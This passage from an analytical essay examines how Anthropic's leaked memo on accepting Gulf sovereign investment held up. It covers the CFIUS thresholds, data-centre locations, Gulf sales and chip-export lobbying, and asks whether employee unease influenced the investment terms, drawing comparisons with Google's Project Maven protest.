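Ordinary financial reports don't count as technical information. A fund that buys 2% of Anthropic, reads the accounts and votes once a year is therefore probably outside the committee's jurisdiction, even if a government owns the fund and a national security adviser chairs it.

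State ownership matters more for the duty to notify the committee. Investors must file in advance, for example, when a foreign government holds a large interest in a buyer acquiring at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. MGX and QIA are far below that 25% threshold.

No CFIUS review of either fund's investment is publicly known. One could have taken place, since the committee keeps its cases confidential and companies sometimes file voluntarily to avoid trouble later. The rules also gave Anthropic a practical reason to keep Gulf stakes passive, regardless of what its chief executive or staff thought about dictators. Giving MGX an observer's seat could have delayed a funding round by months.

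These rules don't cover the soft power that Amodei described in the memo, which an investor can have without any special rights.

### The memo's limits in December 2026

The memo's published passages set four limits. They have held up as follows:

| Limit | Status |
|---|---|
| Gulf investment is narrow in scope and purely financial | Apparently kept, though an outsider can't rule out a private side agreement |
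| Anthropic refuses if investors ask for more | Not verifiable |
| Anthropic builds no data centres in the region | Kept, as far as is known |
| Anthropic enforces its usage policy on customers there | Not verifiable |

The verdict on the first limit depends on treating a 1% vote as no real say. That is a reasonable reading of the memo, since Amodei's concern was control over the technology, but he could have avoided the question by giving Gulf investors Class N shares. Once Anthropic was selling shares to the public, though, it could do little to keep MGX from buying voting shares.

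### Did the investors ask for more?

Neither Anthropic nor the funds have described the funds asking for anything more than shares. The funds may never have asked, or they may have asked and been refused, or they may have got a small favour that nobody announced.

MGX's dealings with other AI companies suggest what it might have wanted. In France, MGX has announced plans with the AI company Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance to develop up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity, to which Mistral would get priority access. OpenAI joined the Abu Dhabi campus. In both cases MGX or its partners combined an investment in a model developer with a large data-centre project, which is roughly the package Amodei was worried about.

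Anthropic is not known to have agreed to anything similar with MGX, but MGX bought more shares in May and again in November. If Anthropic did turn down a data-centre proposal, the refusal didn't stop MGX from investing again. But MGX may never have made one, in which case Amodei's instruction to "hold firm" has not been tested.

Anthropic did make roughly this kind of deal with a different sovereign wealth fund, Singapore's GIC, which helped lead the February and May rounds. GIC and Macquarie, an Australian financial group, are paying for new data centres that Anthropic will rent, as Dina reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (2026). The sites are in the United States, so Singapore's government couldn't seize the chips. But GIC is now both a shareholder and a landlord, and its relationship with Anthropic is clearly more than purely financial. The memo's limit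 was for the Gulf, and Anthropic seems to have applied it only there.

### Where does Anthropic get its computing power?

Anthropic often rents data-centre space that others build, so the best test of the memo's data-centre limit is whether Anthropic trains or runs its models in the Gulf, regardless of who owns the machines.

The large deals that Anthropic made in 2026 appear to be for data centres in the United States. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* describes an agreement to use all the capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power. In August, Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic would spend about $45 billion over six years on around 460 megawatts of capacity from Nscale, a London company, at a campus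 in West Virginia. The data centres that Macquarie and GIC are funding are also in the United States.

Anthropic has no known deal for computing power in the Gulf. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their clouds and have data centres in the region, so a machine there could in principle answer some customers' questions. That would be very different from training a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, which is what the supply-chain argument was about.

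MGX does, however, make money from Anthropic's demand for computing. It owns shares in SpaceX, which owns Colossus 1 and collects rent from Anthropic for computing capacity. At the October meeting, MGX's directors noted that SpaceX's revenue from such leases was growing faster. Some of the money MGX invests in Anthropic could therefore come back to it indirectly.

This doesn't break the memo's limit, because Colossus 1 is in the United States and MGX is only one of SpaceX's many shareholders. A similar situation could arise with Aligned Data Centers, which MGX and its partners bought and have promised another $5 billion to expand. No lease between Anthropic and Aligned is known. If there were one, MGX would have more direct influence over Anthropic than it does through SpaceX, because a part-owner of the landlord can influence who gets space and at what price. The memo's wording would still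 permit such a lease if the data centres were all in the United States, because the limit depends so heavily on location.

Staying out of the Gulf has also become easier to defend on commercial grounds. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported in September, citing six people, that the UAE was quietly changing its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus because the Iran war had made it reconsider how and where to build critical infrastructure. The memo's published passages don't mention the danger of another country attacking a data centre there, so Anthropic may have avoided that danger by luck.

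Keeping this limit has been fairly easy for Anthropic, because it could find enormous amounts of computing power elsewhere and the Gulf's largest project ran into trouble. Its record so far is therefore only modest evidence of what it would do if it were short of chips and its competitors had 5 gigawatts of computing capacity running in the Gulf.

### Sales to Gulf governments

Anthropic has said that it serves the Middle East commercially, but outsiders can't easily tell what Gulf governments do with Claude. Internet records examined by The Intercept suggest that staff at G42 and MGX can use it. Some uses could be harmless, such as an employee at an investment firm summarising a contract. But G42 has also been linked to state surveillance, which Anthropic's usage policy should prevent Claude from assisting.

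Owning part of Anthropic hasn't made Abu Dhabi an exclusive customer. On 2 November 2026, less than three weeks before the listing, its government signed several agreements with OpenAI after Crown Prince Khaled bin Mohamed met Sam Altman. The agreements are meant to change government services and education (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). MGX also owns shares in OpenAI, so Abu Dhabi profits a little whichever company it buys from. The agreements don't rule out sales of Claude to other Gulf agencies, directly or through a cloud company.

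Anthropic is not publicly known to have cut off or warned a Gulf customer for breaking its rules. This could mean that no customer broke them, that Anthropic didn't notice, or that it closed an account without saying so publicly. Companies seldom announce which customers they have suspended.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon offers some indirect evidence that the company could refuse Abu Dhabi. Anthropic fought the US military over how it could use Claude, even though the American government is a more important customer than any Gulf agency and has far more power to hurt the company. But that dispute became public, which put pressure on Anthropic to stand by its rules. A dispute with an Emirati security service would probably stay private, so Anthropic would have less to lose by giving way.

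### Did its position on Gulf chips soften?

The memo didn't promise that Anthropic would keep lobbying against chip exports to the Gulf. But lobbying is where the soft power Amodei feared would most likely have an effect.

Before the Gulf money arrived, Anthropic had backed the diffusion rule. WIRED's article *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quotes Amodei's statement in the memo that Anthropic had "vociferously pushed for not allowing big data centers in the Middle East".

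Both funds were shareholders by May 2026, when Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of "authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party". The Intercept says that the paper concentrates on China, and describes it as a full-throated embrace of "data center nationalism". But the paper's wording still covers any authoritarian government, so Anthropic had not dropped its general position. It could have written only about China if it had wanted to spare its Gulf investors.

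Even so, the emphasis had moved away from the Middle East. An investor in Abu Dhabi would be less likely to feel singled out by a paper about the Chinese Communist Party than by one about large data centres in the Gulf.

The timing makes it difficult to blame the Gulf money. The Trump administration had scrapped the diffusion rule almost four months before Anthropic announced QIA's first investment. By 2026 Anthropic had little chance of reversing the government's support for Gulf data centres and was in a dispute with the administration over the Pentagon. Even without Gulf investment, it could sensibly have focused on exports to China, where it had a better chance of influencing policy.

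Better evidence would be a draft that Anthropic softened, or a staff member's account of being told to leave the Gulf out. No such evidence is public. A new American proposal to restrict chip exports to the UAE or Qatar would be a clear test, since Anthropic would have to decide whether to back it.

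## Did employee unease change the terms, the sources or the safeguards?

Amodei kept fairly close to the plan he described in the memo, and nothing public suggests that employees made him change it. They could have influenced the plan before he announced it, though that would be very hard to detect from outside.

### Protest, bargaining and anticipation

Staff can influence a decision like this in three ways. They can protest openly, which can force leaders to reverse it. They can bargain, which leaves the decision in place but changes its terms. Or leaders can anticipate objections and, before anyone complains, design a decision that staff will accept. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this last way the rule of anticipated reactions.

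When staff protest, they leave petitions and resignation letters, and when they bargain, there is usually an earlier version of the deal to compare with the later one. But when an executive changes a plan because he expects staff to object, there is often no record. Suppose Amodei had briefly considered letting a Gulf fund send an observer to board meetings, then dropped the idea because he thought his researchers would hate it. No document would record the idea, and he might not be sure himself whether he had dropped it because of them or because he disliked it too. If he had judged their mood correctly, they would have accepted the plan quietly, and their reaction would look much the same as if they had never cared.

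*How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* reports that in 2019 OpenAI's safety team delayed a $1 billion investment by Microsoft for several months. The team worried that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained, might turn out to be artificial general intelligence. Amodei was a leader of OpenAI's safety work at the time. The story comes from one former OpenAI leader, but if it is right, Amodei probably would not have needed a petition in 2025 to know that unhappy staff can delay an investment.

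### What Google's staff achieved over Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. By early April 2018 more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*).

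Google first offered a compromise. Diane Greene, its cloud chief, told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles and would take no more work of this kind until it had them. She also apologised for signing the contract without such principles, according to Fortune (2018), which drew on a Defense One article.

The employees kept protesting. Their letter passed 4,000 signatures, and at least a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). An email to the signers that afternoon began "Today was big," according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018).

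The causal link here is unusually clear. Google's own employees pressed a specific demand, and management gave way about two months after their letter became public. They had asked Google to cancel the contract, but it let the work run until March 2019. They also won the principles, which included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and in 2026 agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". About a thousand people signed an open letter against that deal, but Google kept it. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that staff had lost leverage because the industry had been laying people off, Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists that employees used to organise, and management could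 point to competitors with similar contracts. Amodei made much the same argument about competitors in the memo.

The lack of a petition at Anthropic is weaker evidence than it would have been at Google. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, so the signers were roughly 5% of its workforce. At a company of 1,000 people, 5% is only 50, who could argue with the chief executive on Slack instead. But there was no reversal at Anthropic, and one would have been visible at a company of any size.

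AI researchers may still have had leverage elsewhere in 2026, even though Google refused to change course. That October, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped the second half of a $50 million pledge to a political committee that lobbies against AI regulation. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026) attributes this to a staff revolt and fear of losing talent to Anthropic.

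Anthropic's employees would have found it harder to make that threat over Gulf money. OpenAI and xAI already had MGX as an investor, so moving to either would not have been much of a protest. Employees could have gone to Google or Meta, but both had drawbacks for someone worried about safety.

### Amodei's apology in March 2026

In late February 2026 the Trump administration broke with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Within hours Amodei wrote staff a furious memo calling OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon "safety theater" and some of Sam Altman's public statements "straight up lies". The memo leaked on 4 March. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

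The known pressure came from outside the company. Nolan reports a backlash among people who had broadly sympathised with Anthropic in the dispute. They pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic's position. According to Semafor, the White House had been looking for a way to calm things down when the memo leaked. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) says the memo jeopardised negotiations. Anthropic's own staff may also have complained, but nobody has reported it.

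The apology didn't change Anthropic's policy. Amodei kept both restrictions on military use and still planned to challenge the Pentagon in court, though he made a conciliatory promise to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during a transition. Outsiders got him to take back his words very quickly when relations with the government were at stake.

Amodei is not known to have apologised for the Gulf memo. The Gulf governments had the best reason to take offence, but Qatar's fund invested six weeks after he wrote it. The leak therefore did not obviously damage anything he needed, and bad press alone does not seem to have persuaded him to apologise.

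He may still have written the limits partly with the press in mind, since he expected accusations of hypocrisy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company later listed his reputation among the risks to its business. A chief executive who worries about press coverage has a reason to limit Gulf investors' involvement, whatever his employees think.

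### Terms, sources and safeguards

If staff had influenced the Gulf investments, the effect should be visible in at least one of these outcomes:

| | Before the memo | In the memo | Afterwards | What staff influence would predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Non-voting shares for FTX; the Long-Term Benefit Trust | "Purely financial" investment | No special rights known; MGX has perhaps 1% of the general vote | Tighter terms for Gulf funds than for similar investors |
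| Sources | Saudi buyers refused, an Abu Dhabi buyer not | The UAE and Qatar | QIA within six weeks, MGX within seven months, then more from both | Gulf money comes late, in small amounts or not at all |
| Safeguards | Opposition to Gulf data centres; the usage policy | Both kept; refuse further demands | No Gulf data centre and no new safeguard known | A new check, such as a role for the trust |

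#### Terms

The promise of purely financial investment is easy to explain without staff pressure. Anthropic had already taken FTX's money without giving it voting rights. CFIUS rules gave Anthropic a legal reason to keep foreign stakes passive. As demand for its shares grew, it also had less reason to offer any investor extra rights.

The trust also predates the memo. When its Series C funding round closed in 2023, Anthropic created the special shares that let the trustees choose directors. The founders' voting control came later, but it protects them against all outside shareholders, not just the Gulf funds.

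Anthropic doesn't seem to have given the Gulf funds non-voting Class N shares, one concession staff might have won if they had bargained over the terms. Employees had little formal power to insist on it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company would create employees' special Class E shares only just before the listing, and by then both funds had invested at least twice.

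#### Sources

The absence of a Saudi fund would suit an uneasy employee, but the founders may simply have kept to their reported refusal of 2024.

However, they don't seem to have ruled out every indirect route for Saudi money. The Information's profile says that in March 2026 Amodei visited Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law, and that they discussed whether Kushner's investment firm might want to invest in Anthropic. The account comes from one person briefed on the meeting. Kushner's firm has raised much of its money from Gulf state funds, including Saudi Arabia's. Kushner did not invest, but a company anxious about its employees' feelings on Gulf money would probably not have sought investment from his firm.

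The timing of MGX's investment is more informative. In July 2025 Amodei could tell staff that Anthropic might badly need the Gulf's money. By February 2026 other investors were offering so much that the company could easily have left the Gulf funds out. If the founders were reluctant to take the money and many employees opposed it, this was an easy chance to please those employees, but Anthropic made MGX a co-leader of the round.

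Perhaps staff had stopped worrying by then, or the founders had made the funds a promise in 2025 that they didn't want to break. The founders may also have wanted to stay on good terms with a rich investor in case the market worsened. None of these explanations suggests that employees had much influence over whose money the company took.

#### Safeguards

As far as is known, the memo's safeguards were mostly existing policies. The instruction to "hold firm" against further demands may have been new, but it follows fairly directly from wanting a purely financial investor.

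Google's staff, by comparison, got new written principles after their protest. Nobody has reported anything similar at Anthropic, such as a cap on Gulf ownership or a promise to tell staff what the funds had asked for. Amodei might have made such a promise privately.

Anthropic also loosened a safeguard that many of its researchers presumably cared about more. Early in 2026 it withdrew a promise not to release models unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Information's profile. Amodei had made a similar argument about Gulf money. Many employees may have agreed with the change, so it doesn't prove that the founders ignored them. But the change makes it less likely that staff could have made the company stricter about investors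 than its leaders wanted.

### How much do the limits reveal?

The limits in the memo are roughly what a worried employee would have asked for. Whether they are a sign of staff pressure depends on how likely Amodei was to write them anyway.

Suppose 1,000 companies are in Anthropic's position, and the leaders of half of them face staff pressure, which here includes complaints they only expect. Of the companies with pressure, 95% write limits like the memo's, as do 85% of the others. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that pressure never makes a company less likely to write limits.

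Then 475 companies with pressure write limits, and so do 425 without it. Someone who sees the limits should therefore put the chance of pressure at

475 ÷ (475 + 425) ≈ 53%,

barely more than the 50% they started with.

The chance that pressure made the difference is much smaller. Of the 475 companies that had pressure and wrote limits, 425 would have written them anyway. The other 50 wrote them because of staff pressure, and 50 out of 900 is about 6%.

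If only 30% of companies would write limits without pressure, the chance that staff applied pressure rises to 475 ÷ (475 + 150) = 76%, and the chance that it made the difference rises to 325 ÷ 625 = 52%. The limits would then be decent evidence that staff mattered.

Anthropic looks more like the first case, because it had its own precedents and legal reasons for limits like these. The 85% estimate is too high if the founders would have given Gulf funds more when nobody was watching, but little in the founders' earlier behaviour suggests that.

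### Did staff matter?

One reason to think employee unease had an effect is that Amodei depended heavily on his staff. In July 2025 he told Kantrowitz that good staff can make up for a much smaller budget. If he believed that, losing a few dozen researchers over Gulf money might have hurt Anthropic more than doing without the money.

He also worked hard to keep their trust. On a podcast in early 2026, he said he spoke frankly "to get a reputation of telling the company the truth" (Fortune, 2026). A leader who wants that reputation can't easily hide an embarrassing shareholder from his colleagues. If he knows he will have to explain a deal to them, he has a reason to choose one he can defend. The memo fits this quite well. He spent much of it on the drawbacks of his own plan, which suggests that his readers' opinion mattered to him.

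But all of this is also consistent with a chief executive who had made up his mind and wanted to be honest about it. Vendrov found Anthropic's leaders open to criticism, but he had expected to help set the company's strategy for deploying AI, and they had already made most of the decisions. That is not very surprising for a junior employee, but it shows that a company can argue openly with its staff without giving them much say.

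Amodei doesn't seem to be easily swayed by other people. Few of the people close to Anthropic who spoke to The Information could name anyone with a notable influence on him besides his co-founders and his wife. He insisted on keeping filters against bioweapons when the finance team complained that they were reducing profits, and he rejected a director's suggestion of a campaign to improve AI's public image. These examples involve advice from individuals, which may be easier to ignore than the risk that many researchers will leave.

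The founders' own views are enough to explain the plan. In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, who had listed ways in which Anthropic seemed to be departing from its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which Amodei wrote that many of Calvin's complaints followed from a strategy the company had held for years. He argued that Anthropic's good example counts for much more if the company is at the frontier, and he cited its support for export controls as one of the costly things it had done for safety. The memo's plan was to take Gulf money but keep the data centres out of the Gulf. Someone who believes that Anthropic must stay at the frontier, and that autocracies must not get the chips, could easily arrive at that plan without pressure from employees.

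Founders and staff probably agreed about a lot of this, so it is hard to separate their influence. Anthropic hired people who shared its leaders' beliefs, so the limits that would satisfy employees were often the ones the founders wanted anyway. Even the full Slack discussion might not show who had influenced whom. A clear test would need an issue on which most staff disagreed with the founders, and there is no sign that Gulf money was one. More than 100 protesters, including the former employee Jacob Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing. They came to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI, Nolan reports, and not because of Gulf shareholders.

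Overall, the evidence moderately favours the view that staff made little difference to the money itself. Protest did not reverse the decision. It is possible but unlikely that staff bargained for concessions, because none of the Gulf funds' terms look like a concession to employees, and Anthropic kept accepting the funds' money after it had stopped needing it. It is much harder to rule out that Amodei was influenced by objections he expected from staff. Expecting them may well explain why he wrote such a long and candid memo, and perhaps why he spelled out the limits in it, but he would probably have kept to similar limits anyway.
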